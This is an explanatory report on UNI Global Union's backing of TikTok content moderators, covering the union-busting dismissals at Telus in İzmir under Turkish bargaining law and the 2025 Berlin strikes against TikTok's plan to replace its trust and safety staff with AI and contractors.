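# UNI Global Union's support for TikTok moderators in Türkiye and Germany

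## UNI Global Union and the people who moderate TikTok

UNI Global Union is an international federation of service workers' trade unions based in Nyon, Switzerland. It has backed TikTok content moderators, who review videos and decide whether they break the platform's rules, in two labour disputes. One began in İzmir, Türkiye, where moderators organized in 2024 at Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company. Telus then dismissed union supporters. In the other, moderators employed directly by TikTok in Berlin went on strike in 2025 after TikTok decided to close their department and hand the work to AI and contractors.

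The two groups did much the same job but had different employers. That difference determined whom their unions could bargain with or strike against, and how much an international federation could help them.

### What a moderator does

Most videos TikTok removes never reach a human reviewer. Software scans uploads and deletes those it classes as violations, while people review the cases it cannot settle and recheck some of its decisions. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide, roughly 0.5% of all uploads, and automated systems accounted for about 153 million of them, according to the company's figures in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok restored 8.4 million videos after a further review. The automated share looks higher in the EU, where 94.1% of some 104 million removals happened without human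 review, according to Social Media Today's report on TikTok's filing for the first half of 2026.

The number of removals is a poor measure of moderators' work because it excludes the videos they watch and leave up, and the clips they label to train software. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* (June 2025) argues that automation depends on moderators throughout, because they produce the training data, correct the errors and handle posts that involve sarcasm or local culture. Moderators told UNI they believed their labels were used to train AI, but none that UNI met had heard this from an employer. Some platforms let moderators blur violent images, but many of those UNI interviewed left the blur off because they had to see the details to label them correctly, and using it made them fall behind on their targets.

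Thirteen current and former moderators described the job in İzmir for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025). They screen videos mainly in Turkish, Kurdish, Arabic and Azerbaijani, and remove those involving terrorism, child abuse, self-harm and animal cruelty. Telus checks their decisions against those of a separate team, and their accuracy must not fall below 94%. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI that the daily target had more than doubled within a year, so staff watched videos at double or triple speed. In some workplaces, productivity bonuses make up half of a moderator's pay.

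### Whose employees they are

TikTok employs some moderators directly and contracts other moderation work to outsourcing companies, known in the industry as business process outsourcing firms, or BPOs. Its Berlin moderators worked in its trust and safety department, which moderates content and protects users. The İzmir moderators work on TikTok videos, but Telus employs them.

A collective agreement, a binding contract on pay or conditions, must be signed by an employer, and strikers can withhold their labour only from their employer. In Berlin, TikTok employed the moderators, so a union could put its demands to the company that had decided to close their department. In İzmir, a union could ask only Telus to bargain, although Telus controls only part of what moderators complain about. UNI wrote in its report that the platforms largely set the training, review policies, software and performance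 measures, regardless of who employs the moderators. Özlem, a Telus worker in Türkiye using a pseudonym, said in UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025) that when moderators told managers about their distress, the managers replied that TikTok, the client, required these conditions. A client can also take its business elsewhere. UNI reported several cases in which moderators who complained or tried to organize faced threats to move the contract to another country.

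TikTok told the Bureau that its agreements with outsourcing companies required well-being support for workers. The company meant this as a defence, but it also shows that TikTok can write working conditions into these contracts, which is roughly what UNI is asking it to do.

About 40,000 people worked in trust and safety for TikTok worldwide in early 2025, a figure that *TikTok Slashes Trust and Safety Team* (Goh, 2025) attributed to the company. In March of that year, the Bureau described them as moderators and other safety workers, thousands of them at outsourcing companies such as Telus. TikTok had laid off hundreds of employees in October 2024, many of them in Malaysia, and made further redundancies in trust and safety in February 2025. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2025, filed under Californian law, refers only to "thousands" of trust and safety professionals.

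The EU has firmer numbers because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish them. Euronews (2024) reported 6,354 TikTok moderators for the first half of 2024. Two years later TikTok had 3,738, a fall of 41%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). These figures fit poorly with UNI's 2025 claim that AI transforms moderation jobs and does not eliminate them. However, they do not prove that all of the roughly 2,600 jobs were lost to software, because TikTok has also been moving parts of its trust and safety workforce into central hubs, as it confirmed for Marketing-Interactive's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs in latest global restructuring*.

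### What UNI can and cannot do

UNI's members are unions, through which it represents more than 20 million service workers in 11 sectors, according to UNI Global Union's *Service Workers Rising Together*. UNI puts its reach at 150 countries. Christy Hoffman has been General Secretary since 2018 and was re-elected unanimously at the August 2023 congress in Philadelphia (UNI Global Union, 2023). The same congress made Gerard Dwyer President. UNI Europa, the regional body in Brussels, has 320 affiliated unions, according to Eurofound's *UNI Europa*, and published several of the statements on İzmir.

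According to its *Annual Report 2024*, UNI Global Union helps pay for more than 100 organizers through its Organizing Fund, which relies mainly on voluntary contributions from member unions. In 2024, UNI also helped bring together 50 investors, with $1.2 trillion under management, who urged Amazon to stop its anti-union practices.

UNI's most substantial tool is the global agreement, in which a multinational promises to respect union rights wherever it operates. UNI has signed more than 50. The one most relevant to TikTok's moderators dates from December 2022 and covers Teleperformance, a very large outsourcing company that, like Telus, moderates for TikTok. Under this agreement, Teleperformance's managers in Romania agreed to stay neutral on whether workers joined a union. They also let UNI's Romanian affiliate, SITT, speak to new recruits and send a monthly newsletter to the company's roughly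 1,800 employees there, according to UNI Europa's *UNI and Teleperformance move forward with global agreement in Romania*. SITT recruited over 1,200 workers and in August 2024 negotiated a first collective agreement, with pay rises of five to six per cent.

UNI could not have done that bargaining itself. It has members in a workplace only through national unions, so it cannot call a strike or sign a wage agreement. In Türkiye, only a Turkish union can negotiate for a workplace, and the labour ministry decides whether it has enough members to do so.

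UNI also cannot force a company to sign an agreement, and it had outside help in Colombia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023) reports that Teleperformance guaranteed its 40,000 workers there the right to form a union after journalists had investigated the conditions of its TikTok moderators and the deputy labour minister had opened a government probe. The organizing that follows an agreement costs money, and that funding can disappear. When US government aid stopped in January 2025, 22 organizers on the Teleperformance work in Central America and the Philippines lost their jobs.

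Telus, by contrast, lists unionization among the risks to its business in its 2024 annual report, as UNI pointed out. When an employer is unwilling to cooperate, UNI can only use publicity and put pressure on people the employer has to listen to. Hoffman turned to Telus's clients in March 2025, arguing in UNI Europa's *New firings at Telus in Türkiye renew calls to stop union busting* that TikTok and Alphabet profit from the moderators' labour and must take responsibility for their conditions.

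### An alliance of moderators' unions

Outsourcing companies can shift moderation between countries. With UNI's support, the unions launched a cross-border body, the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, in Nairobi on 30 April 2025. UNI was already working there through a project, described in Paris Peace Forum's *Africa Tech Workers Rising, Kenya* (2025), that recruits and trains leaders among moderators and other data workers.

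Moderators belong to the alliance through their unions. The founding unions came from Ghana, Kenya, Türkiye, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines, and the organizers expected Germany and Ireland to follow, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators*. The alliance plans to run joint campaigns, study occupational health, and bargain with the technology companies as well as their contractors. Bargaining with the technology companies is the ambitious aim, because a union at a single supplier has no claim to negotiate with TikTok, though unions at many of its suppliers might together be able to get it to negotiate.

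The alliance's first act, on 18 June 2025, was to call on TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt eight "protocols" throughout their supply chains, as announced in UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025). *The People Behind the Screens*, which UNI released the same day, has the details:

- Moderators would see the most disturbing material for at most one hour a day and five hours a week, blurred or in greyscale where possible, and could ask for a different queue without penalty.
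- Employers would drop quotas for that material, and workers could contest an algorithm's decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal.
- Training on trauma would take place in paid hours before the first exposure and again every year. Managers would have to take it too. Confidentiality agreements could no longer cover working conditions.
- Counselling would be available around the clock, from therapists independent of the employer, and would continue for at least 24 months after a contract ends.
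- Jobs would be permanent and full-time, at a living wage.
- Workers would elect their own representatives to joint health and safety committees.
- A migrant's work permit would not depend on a single employer, and neither would housing.
- Employers would give unions access to staff, refrain from interfering, and bargain with recognized unions.

UNI drew on the practices of emergency services, some of which rotate staff out of homicide or child abuse units after a set time. None of its examples includes an hourly cap, so the one-hour figure is UNI's own. In UNI's survey of 206 moderators, about 81% said their employer should do more for their mental health. The sample is small for an industry in which TikTok alone counted 40,000 safety workers, and UNI has a stake in the debate.

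The protocols are not binding. Telus told TIME that it believed it already complied with all eight, but moderators in İzmir gave the Bureau a different account of counselling. They said they could see a company psychologist only during their breaks, whereas UNI wants these sessions held in paid working hours. Telus answered that it offered "unlimited wellness breaks". An elected safety committee of the kind UNI proposes could check which account is right.

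UNI is no longer the only organization working in this field. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* on Data Workers United, a network whose online opening in late November 2026 drew more than a hundred people. Data workers run it with a research institute and a Berlin NGO, using philanthropic funding. The network is not a union, but it plans to train workers and support them in disputes.

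### The national unions

ver.di, Germany's united services union and a UNI affiliate, led the Berlin strikes. It had dealt with Telus before. In 2023 Telus suspended a German moderator who had spoken to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, about working conditions, and ver.di took legal action and got him reinstated.

The United Steelworkers, a North American union, represents Telus's telecom workers in Canada, the corporate group's home country. A delegation from the union's Local 1944 travelled to İzmir in August 2025, according to People's Voice's *Global union effort demands Telus respect its workers and their rights*. Working with UNI and other unions, those at the meeting called on Telus to respect the right to organize and bargain in every country where it operates, and to guarantee common minimum standards on pay, workload and mental health.

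Çağrı-İş, the union in İzmir, organizes call-centre workers and moderators under its president, Cihan Sezer. It is probably not a UNI affiliate. In an early 2025 statement on the dismissals, UNI Global Union called the Steelworkers its affiliate but Çağrı-İş simply a union. UNI Europa's *TikTok workers sue Telus for being fired, investigation reveals* calls it a "local union", and Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union* describes it as independent. UNI has called other Turkish unions affiliates, including the journalists' union TGS in its annual report and Tez-Koop-İş, which represents workers at the shoe retailer Deichmann, in UNI Europa's *UNI calls on Deichmann to stop shameful union busting in Türkiye*. Affiliation is also a formal step. The Icelandic union Efling (2025) announced its own only after UNI's World Executive Board had voted on it.

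The published list of countries in the moderators' alliance includes Türkiye but does not include union names. Because a second Turkish union, Sosyal-İş, has also been active in the Telus campaign, the list does not establish that Çağrı-İş belongs to the alliance. Membership in the alliance would not make a union a member of UNI. Whether or not Çağrı-İş is an affiliate, UNI called on Telus to reinstate the dismissed workers, recognize Çağrı-İş and start negotiating.

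## The dismissals at Telus in İzmir and the fight for union recognition

Çağrı-İş recruited workers at Telus mainly over complaints about low pay and pressure at work, according to its president, Cihan Sezer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that about 1,000 people review TikTok videos for Telus in Türkiye. Its 13 interviews give the most detailed account of their working conditions.

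### Pay, targets and breaks

The moderators earned between 19,000 and 35,000 lira a month (£400 to £738), according to the interviews and to payslips that the Bureau saw. The minimum wage rose by 30% in January 2025, from about 17,000 lira to 22,000 lira, so the lowest figure probably dates from 2024.

Telus replied that it had raised pay in Türkiye by an average of 44% that same month, and TELUS Digital (2025) repeated the figure in a statement of 11 April. Annual inflation stood at 39% in February. For someone whose last rise had come a year earlier, 44% was a real rise of three to four per cent, and the average shows little about what the lowest-paid workers received. Telus also pointed to sports cards and free health insurance for employees' families.

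Shifts last eight or nine hours, some overnight, with a 45-minute lunch break and four 15-minute breaks. A moderator told Labor Notes that people who miss the 94% accuracy target lose bonuses "or worse". The Bureau quotes no reply from Telus about the target.

Almost all 13 interviewees said the work had affected them, and several reported depression, stress or trouble sleeping. They had to use break time to see a company psychologist, and two said they could not get a session because the psychologists were overbooked. Telus answered that licensed psychologists oversee its well-being programme and that it rotates staff between teams to limit their exposure. It also said it offers unlimited wellness breaks, which may be consistent with the moderators' accounts. One worker told Labor Notes that managers mark people as underperforming if they use too many "well-being minutes", so workers may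 avoid taking breaks even when there is no formal limit.

### From the first members to the dismissals

Çağrı-İş began organizing at Telus at the start of 2024. Deniz, a moderator to whom the Bureau gave a pseudonym, joined and then began persuading colleagues to do the same. By July 60% of the staff had joined, according to the union, and the labour ministry had granted it bargaining authorization, the official finding that a union has enough members to negotiate for a workplace.

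Telus immediately objected in the labour court. Ülkü, another moderator, said that many workers then lost hope in the union, and that he spent the following months trying to keep their spirits up. Union supporters held protests, meetings and walkouts, first for recognition and later also for the return of dismissed colleagues.

On 7 January 2025 Telus dismissed Hasan Hüseyin Yavuz, a leading union member, and workers began an ongoing protest at the İzmir site. UNI Global Union said Telus had dismissed 15 union members in total. Çağrı-İş complained that managers were denying breaks to workers still on the job and using performance targets to wear them down.

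About 30 more people lost their jobs in the week of 15 March. They included union supporters, though UNI Europa did not say how many. By then 15 workers had sued Telus, apparently the same 15 whom UNI had counted.

Yavuz's dismissal is the earliest with an exact date, and Ülkü also lost his job in early 2025. No published account dates a dismissal to 2024, but in its March statement UNI Global Union said the first 15 took place in "previous months", which could include late 2024.

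### What Telus said, and what the workers have to prove

Telus told the Bureau that every dismissal followed documented misconduct, poor performance or a workforce reduction. It mentioned one case of vandalism and one worker who had made threatening statements. Telus dismissed Deniz after she attended a protest, citing a headcount reduction in her department. Ülkü's managers told him that his team was shrinking and that he was among its low performers. He said he had received no warning, training or improvement plan beforehand. Labor Notes reports that Telus made many of the dismissals under "Code 25", which deprives a worker of severance pay and unemployment benefit.

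In Turkish courts, an employer has to prove a valid reason for a dismissal, but a worker who alleges a union motive has to prove it, and union membership alone is not enough. İstanbul Bölge Adliye Mahkemesi (2026), a regional court of appeal, explained how judges test for that motive in a January 2026 ruling on an unrelated case about a driver and the metalworkers' union. Judges compare the people an employer dismissed with those it kept and those it hired. In the driver's case, 88% of the workers who lost their jobs after refusing a transfer to a subcontractor were union members. Seven people who had resigned from the union were still employed, and none of the 25 new recruits belonged to it. The court concluded that the company had wanted to get rid of the union.

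Nobody has published figures of this kind for Telus. The count of 15 covers only union members, so it cannot show whether Telus singled them out. If 60% of the staff belonged to the union, a random cut of 30 people would have included about 18 members. The timing helps the workers' case more, because judges also consider whether an authorization procedure was under way, as it was at Telus.

A worker who proves that a dismissal had a union motive is entitled to at least a year's pay whether or not the employer takes them back, and the employer can refuse. Even 15 court victories would therefore not guarantee the reinstatement that UNI and Çağrı-İş demand. Evren Çıldır, a lawyer for the Telus workers, expected the cases to take some months. The driver lost his job in September 2022 and waited more than three years for the appeal ruling.

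### How an objection stops bargaining

Çağrı-İş had a majority and an authorization from the ministry, and still could not make Telus negotiate. The reason lies in Law 6356, the Turkish act on unions and collective agreements. It sorts workplaces into 20 sectors (*işkolu*), and a union may act only in the sector in which it was founded, as Yargıtay (2025), Türkiye's Court of Cassation, restated in September 2025. From there the route to the bargaining table runs as follows:

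1. At least 1% of all the workers in the sector must belong to the union.
2. On the day it applies, the union must also have more than half of the workers at the workplace as members. For an enterprise with several workplaces, 40% is enough.
3. The ministry checks its own records. If the union qualifies, the ministry notifies the employer and the sector's other unions within six working days.
4. The employer then has six working days to object in court, with reasons and concrete evidence.
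5. Under Article 43/5, an objection suspends the authorization until the judgment is final, appeals included.

Judges must settle a simple dispute about the count within six working days, but the law sets no deadline for the first court when an objection requires a hearing. Each of the two appeal courts has a month to rule, though this deadline does not seem to be binding in practice.

A case that the Court of Cassation decided on 12 February 2026 shows how long the delay could be (Yargıtay, 2026). The transport union Taşıma-İş had applied on 5 October 2016 to represent a workplace where 28 of the 42 workers were members. The employer argued that its other units should be counted too, which would have raised the total to 61 workers and left the union short of half. Two lower courts agreed. The Court of Cassation overruled them because the ministry's records placed the other units in the metal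 sector, while the workplace was in transport. It took nine years and four months to establish that the union had had a majority from the start. At that pace, Çağrı-İş would get its final judgment in late 2033.

After nine years without a collective agreement, the losing employer had to pay only 45,000 lira towards the other side's legal fees, about two months' minimum wage at the early 2025 rate, plus a few thousand lira in court costs.

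Because the law counts members on the day of the application, Telus could not cancel the union's majority by dismissing people afterwards. Litigation could still weaken the union, because a union that cannot negotiate has little to offer its members. UNI Europa warned that support for Çağrı-İş could shrink during years in court. *Toplu İş Sözleşmesi Yetkisine İlişkin Yasal Düzenlemelerin Gözden Geçirilmesi Gerekliliği* (Öztürk Yılmaz, 2024), a law review article on bargaining authorization, describes the same effect across the country. In February 2024, the Constitutional Court had called the delays a structural problem in a case brought by another transport union, Nakliyat-İş. The Official Gazette published that decision in June, about a month before the ministry authorized Çağrı-İş.

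### The argument about the sector

TELUS Digital also argues that Çağrı-İş "no longer met the criteria" to represent its employees after a 2024 court ruling in another company's case led to a sector reclassification. It attributed the change to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. Labor Notes adds that the change moved call-centre staff out of communications and grouped them with general office workers. Neither source gives the ruling's exact date or number, so the argument is hard to check.

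Türkiye used to place call centres in the communications business in sector 7 (communications) and all others in sector 10, which covers trade, office work, education and fine arts. The Council of State annulled the entry for communications call centres in March 2019, according to a footnote in Çalışma ve Sosyal Güvenlik Bakanlığı's *İşkolları Yönetmeliği*, the labour ministry's regulation on sectors. The ministry then moved all call centres into communications in September 2021 through *İşkolları Yönetmeliğinde Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Yönetmelik* (2021). If Telus and Labor Notes describe the 2024 ruling correctly, it undid that move.

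Labor Notes wrongly concludes from this that general office workers are not allowed union representation. Sector 10 had 321,771 union members in January 2025, the third-highest total of any sector, according to *Çalışma Hayatı İstatistikleri Aylık E-Bülten Temmuz 2025* (2025), the statistical bulletin of the Çalışma ve Sosyal Güvenlik Bakanlığı. The obstacle is that Çağrı-İş belongs to the communications sector and may not act in another one.

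The 1% rule makes this a major obstacle. Communications was the smallest sector, with 89,752 workers, so a union there needed about 900 members to meet the threshold. Sector 10 had 4,469,945 workers, so a union there needed about 44,700. *Çağrı merkezleri* (bianet, 2026) cites an industry association's figure of just over 175,000 call-centre employees in Türkiye, including managers. A new union for call-centre workers alone would have to sign up about a quarter of them before it could negotiate for a single office.

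For the 2024 authorization, however, Article 5/2 of the same law favours Çağrı-İş. Once the authorization process for a new collective agreement has begun, a change of sector takes effect only in the next bargaining round, and courts may not delay an authorization case until a dispute about the sector is resolved. Legislators wrote the rule because employers had used such disputes to block bargaining. Yargıtay relied on it in the Taşıma-İş case and added that a union must be able to trust the ministry's records when it organizes.

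Çağrı-İş seems to be in the same position. The ministry authorized it in July 2024, so its records must still have placed Telus in communications, and Telus's phrase "no longer" implies that the union once qualified. But no published ruling applies Article 5/2 to Telus, so its application here is an inference. The missing date matters because the rule would not protect the union if the reclassification took effect before the union applied for authorization. Telus could also argue that the rule covers only a change in one workplace's classification, whereas the Council of State reclassified a whole line of work.

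Yargıtay (2025) described in another judgment how a workplace's registered sector can change. The ministry issues a finding and publishes it in the Official Gazette, and anyone affected may challenge it in court. The union can point out that Telus has cited a ruling about another company, but no such finding about its own site in İzmir.

Even a complete victory might give Çağrı-İş only one collective agreement, because the union would need a new authorization for the next one, and the reclassification would apply by then.

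### The campaign abroad

Telus could end the wait by withdrawing its objection, as protesters in İzmir demanded. UNI Global Union and the United Steelworkers tried to persuade the company to recognize the union. When UNI demanded reinstatement and negotiations early in 2025, the Steelworkers publicly backed the moderators. LabourStart, an online campaigning network for unions, generated thousands of protest messages to Telus managers, according to Labor Notes.

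UNI appealed to Telus's clients TikTok and Alphabet on 15 March, the same day as a protest outside the İzmir office and the Bureau's report on the lawsuits. The İzmir moderators review TikTok videos. UNI named Alphabet as one of Telus's largest clients worldwide but did not say that anyone in İzmir works for it. The statement did not ask for a specific step, such as making a contract conditional on union recognition. TikTok's published response covered counselling and well-being but not the union, leaving that question to Telus.

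The Steelworkers' visit to İzmir in August 2025 produced more detailed demands. The participants, together with UNI and a network of other unions, asked Telus for union recognition, common minimum standards, procedures to settle disputes without retaliation, and protection of union members against discrimination. The Canadians also accuse Telus of cutting and outsourcing thousands of jobs at home over the past decade. Michael Phillips, president of the Steelworkers' Local 1944, promised in People's Voice to keep working closely with the Turkish union.

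### No public outcome

By early December 2026, no judgment was public in the 15 dismissal cases or the authorization dispute. The last dated report on the lawsuits is from 15 March 2025, when the workers had just filed them. The last on recognition is from the August 2025 visit, when Telus was still refusing to accept the union a year after the ministry had authorized it. Çağrı-İş has continued to organize call-centre workers. In August 2026, Sezer told bianet that companies trying to cut costs were putting more pressure on these workers every year.

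## The 2025 strikes at TikTok in Berlin

ver.di's dispute with TikTok in Berlin was much shorter than the one in İzmir. It became public in June 2025 and was over by February 2026. The moderators got severance pay, though far less than they had demanded, and no collective agreement.

### The redundancy plan

TikTok's Berlin office, its largest in Germany, had about 400 employees. The company planned to close the office's trust and safety department and give the work to AI and outsourcing companies. The department moderated videos for the German-speaking market, which had about 32 million active users according to ver.di. Some of its staff covered other languages. Hannah, a moderator quoted in ZNetwork's *Workers at Germany’s TikTok Go on Strike*, handled Polish videos.

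Reports put the number of jobs at 150, 160 or 165. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) has the most precise count, listing 150 jobs in trust and safety and 15 in TikTok Live, the department that deals with the platform's content creators. The total of 165 is about 41% of the Berlin staff. Most other sources use 150, but they differ on which jobs it covers. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) gives it for trust and safety alone, while Wapler (2025), in *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok*, asked the Berlin state government about "up to 150" jobs in both departments together. The figure of 160 in Zimmermann and Davies's *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* is probably a rounded total for both.

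Der Tagesspiegel's *TikTok streicht in Berlin Stellen* (2025) reported the job cuts on 26 June 2025, and staff had already been on strike once by 28 July. Eurofound's date of 28 July for the announcement is therefore too late.

TikTok described the plan as a reorganization to consolidate the team "into fewer locations to streamline workflows and improve efficiency", according to its statement to Euronews in Desmarais's *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs*. It added that it was investing another $2 billion in trust and safety that year. Anna Sopel, a TikTok spokesperson, gave The Guardian the same reasons and said the company remained "fully committed to protecting the safety and integrity of our platform".

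TikTok was open about AI's part in the plan, although those quotations do not mention it. The company told the newspaper that automated moderation removes harmful videos before users see them and reduces the number that human moderators have to watch. It also confirmed that contractors would do some of the German work.

### What the works council, the union and each employee could do

German law gives employees three separate ways to respond to a mass redundancy, and the Berlin staff had access to all of them.

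The workers already had a works council, the elected body that represents employees inside a company. Burke (2025), in *Berlin TikTok staff strike over AI replacing jobs*, dates it to October 2022 and writes that TikTok agreed to it only after workers had joined ver.di. Union members sat on the council. According to *Gig Economy*, an article first published in the German weekly Jungle World, ver.di said that around 70% of employees were members of the union. ZNetwork contradicts itself about whether the council existed. It blames the lack of a social plan on the absence of a works council, then reports that the staff founded one in 2022.

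Under sections 111 and following of the Works Constitution Act, an employer planning redundancies on this scale has to negotiate with the works council about two things:

- The reconciliation of interests (*Interessenausgleich*) concerns the cuts themselves: whether they go ahead, when and how. The works council can argue for changes but cannot veto the closure.
- The social plan (*Sozialplan*) concerns compensation. It can include severance, bridging payments, retraining or a transfer company, which employs redundant staff for a limited time while they look for work.

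The works council can force the employer to accept a social plan. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee (*Einigungsstelle*) decides. Each side sends the same number of members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote. In a workplace with 250 to 499 employees, this right applies once 60 people or 15% of the staff are to lose their jobs. TikTok's planned cuts far exceeded both thresholds.

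German law allows unions, but not works councils, to call strikes. The Federal Labour Court ruled on 24 April 2007 that a union can strike for a collective agreement on severance and notice periods even though the works council has the right to negotiate a social plan for the same closure. The court also held that judges may not reject a strike demand for being too high. ver.di therefore took little legal risk in asking for a very large sum. Unlike Çağrı-İş in Türkiye, it also did not need a ministry's permission or proof of a majority.

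German law does not oblige an employer to negotiate with a union. TikTok had to deal with its works council, but it could ignore the union ver.di for as long as it was willing to tolerate strikes.

Individual employees have three weeks after receiving a dismissal letter to challenge it in the labour court. If they win, the dismissal is void and they keep their jobs, but many of these cases end with a payment. Redundant employees have a statutory claim to half a month's pay for each year of service only if the employer offers it in the dismissal letter and they do not sue. Desmarais and Burke both overstate the law when they write that it gives redundant employees this sum, though it is a common yardstick for settlements.

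### What ver.di demanded

ver.di wanted a collective agreement with two main terms, which it published in a statement reproduced in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025). Everyone who lost their job would receive three years' salary as severance, and everyone's notice period would be 12 months longer. Some reports, including WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025), describe the second demand as a notice period of 12 months in total.

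ver.di asked for severance of 36 months' pay, compared with the two months that a moderator with four years' service would get under the usual formula. The union pointed to TikTok's profits and argued that the redundancies made the moderators' specialized training worth much less, so they would need money to retrain. Many were not German citizens, and some could lose their right to live in Germany if they lost their jobs. A longer notice period would have given them more time to find another employer.

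The work itself was another argument for a high payment. Sarah Tegge, a Berlin moderator, told Zimmermann and Davies that she and her colleagues watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day and that people lasted three or four years on average. The state government explained in its reply to Wapler that an employer's duty to protect its employees' health generally ends when they leave. Former employees can claim damages or accident insurance for a mental illness caused by the job, but only under narrow conditions. UNI's protocols call for counselling after a contract ends, but ver.di's two published demands did not include it.

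With both demands, ver.di was trying to make the redundancies more expensive for TikTok and easier on the staff. Neither would have kept the department open, although ver.di publicly objected to the closure and argued that AI could not judge political and cultural context.

### From a protest to a four-day strike

About 50 employees demonstrated in Berlin on 17 July 2025. The first strike followed on 23 July, after TikTok had turned down repeated requests for talks. It was a one-day warning strike meant to get the company to negotiate. The strikers took a boat along the Spree and then held a rally on land. Their slogan was "We trained your machines – pay us what we deserve!", because in the preceding months TikTok had assigned them to train the AI that was to replace them.

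The moderators struck again on 28 July. Three researchers on automated moderation, in coordination with ver.di, sent a message of support for that day's strike assembly. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), a German research institute, published it as *Support for the Workforce of TikTok’s Trust & Safety Department* (2025).

When The Guardian reported on the dispute on 10 August, ver.di had held only the two July strikes. By 23 September there had been five one-day strikes, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*, so three must have taken place in between. Their dates are not public. Eurofound mentions a warning strike in September, which could be one of these three or the longer strike that followed.

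That strike began on 23 September and lasted four days. ver.di used it to bring the moderators together with politicians and experts to discuss AI and its social consequences. On 25 September the strikers held a rally outside the labour court, where a case between TikTok and the works council was pending.

It is unknown how much the strikes disrupted moderation, because neither side published figures. TikTok planned to replace the strikers' work, so they would have leverage only until the replacement was ready. Until then, TikTok still needed moderation to meet its obligations under EU law, which is why ver.di called the work "systemically relevant" in a statement quoted in heise online's *Berlin*.

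### Was it the first strike at a social media platform?

ver.di called the stoppage of 23 July the first strike by employees of a social media platform in Germany, and heise online reported it that way too. No earlier German case is known. ZNetwork goes further and calls it the first in the world, a claim that depends on what counts as a strike. Hundreds of Facebook employees in the United States stopped work for a day in June 2020 over the company's handling of posts by Donald Trump. They did so without a union and without seeking a collective agreement. Moderators in İzmir had also walked out before the Berlin strike, but they worked for Telus and not for a platform. The German claim is the safer one to repeat.

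### How TikTok treated the strikers

After the first strike, TikTok wrote to its Berlin employees, in a message seen by The Guardian, that anyone who wanted to protest during working hours had to tell their manager in advance and request leave. TikTok added that its lawyers were reviewing the situation and that it would contact people individually about violations. ZNetwork later reported that managers had called strikers in for individual talks.

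The message was wrong about German law. The union announces a strike, and employees do not have to ask permission to join it or tell their employer in advance. Kathlen Eggerling, ver.di's lead negotiator, accused TikTok of intimidation and suggested it could use some moderators to fact-check its internal messages.

TikTok also dismissed a union representative shortly after the July strikes. The European Federation of Journalists and ver.di called this retaliation for her part in the strike, and Eggerling said it was meant to frighten other employees. TikTok's reason for the dismissal and any court ruling on it are not public.

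### The case about the conciliation committee

While TikTok refused to meet ver.di, it was talking to the works council, as it told Euronews on the day of the first strike. Those talks did not produce an agreement, and TikTok asked the labour court to set up a conciliation committee. When the four-day strike began, the court had not yet decided. ZNetwork reports that the court later set up the committee, but gives no date.

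TikTok wanted a conciliation committee, even though the committee could impose a social plan on the company, because the negotiations also covered a reconciliation of interests. An employer that dismisses people before seriously attempting such a reconciliation may have to pay them extra compensation, and a serious attempt includes going to the committee. If the attempt fails there, the employer can go ahead with its plan. The committee therefore guaranteed the staff a social plan while also giving TikTok a lawful way to carry out the dismissals.

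The European Federation of Journalists described the case as an attempt to create a legal basis for dismissals without an agreement with ver.di. This is accurate but incomplete, since TikTok never needed ver.di's agreement to dismiss anyone. In a case like this one, a German labour court decides who chairs the committee and how many members each side sends. It does not approve ordinary redundancies in advance, so ZNetwork is less accurate when it writes that the court had "approved the mass layoffs".

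Zimmermann and Davies write that around 160 employees had lost their jobs and that many were "up before the Labor Court". If they were describing the September strike, this was premature, because the general dismissal letters went out only after the social plan was in place. The phrase may refer to the rally, where many of the strikers stood in front of the court.

The state government took no part in the negotiations. In its reply to Wapler on 25 August, it said that it knew only what the press had reported. It listed ways to soften redundancies, such as transfers, shorter hours and retraining, and offered help from the city's business development agency in finding new jobs. It added that platforms can generally decide who or what moderates their content, provided they comply with media law and the EU's Digital Services Act.

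### UNI and the other supporters

ver.di organized the strikes, wrote the demands and spoke for the strikers. According to Burke, it had prepared for the redundancies by bringing together moderators from TikTok and Meta to work out common demands on pay, recognition and compensation.

There is much less evidence of what UNI did. The press reports on the strikes do not credit UNI Global Union or UNI Europa with organizing, paying for or negotiating anything. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, mentions UNI's backing and a UNI Europa memo calling for compensation. This is weak evidence, although it would be normal for UNI to support an affiliate such as ver.di during a strike. *Gig Economy* draws on UNI's earlier work for background, including its survey of moderators and the global alliance of their unions.

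The European Federation of Journalists, a separate organization to which ver.di also belongs, publicly backed the strikers in the week of the four-day strike and urged TikTok to negotiate. Its president, Maja Sever, argued that the strikers were defending freedom of expression and good moderation as well as the terms of their dismissal. The federation did not take part in any talks.

After the strikes began, ver.di heard from labour groups around the world, according to ZNetwork, and TikTok workers in London started to organize.

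### The settlement

The committee's social plan ended the dispute. Its terms come from Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, an undated summary by a news aggregator that was online by February 2026. It names ver.di as the source for some details but does not reproduce the plan itself, so the figures need some caution:

- Everyone receives at least €17,000, and the amount rises with length of service.
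- Parents receive another €3,000 per child, and employees with a disability another €5,000.
- Anyone who gives up the right to sue over the dismissal receives a bonus. The summary does not give the amount.
- Employees whose right to live in Germany depends on their contract get a limited extension of their notice period.

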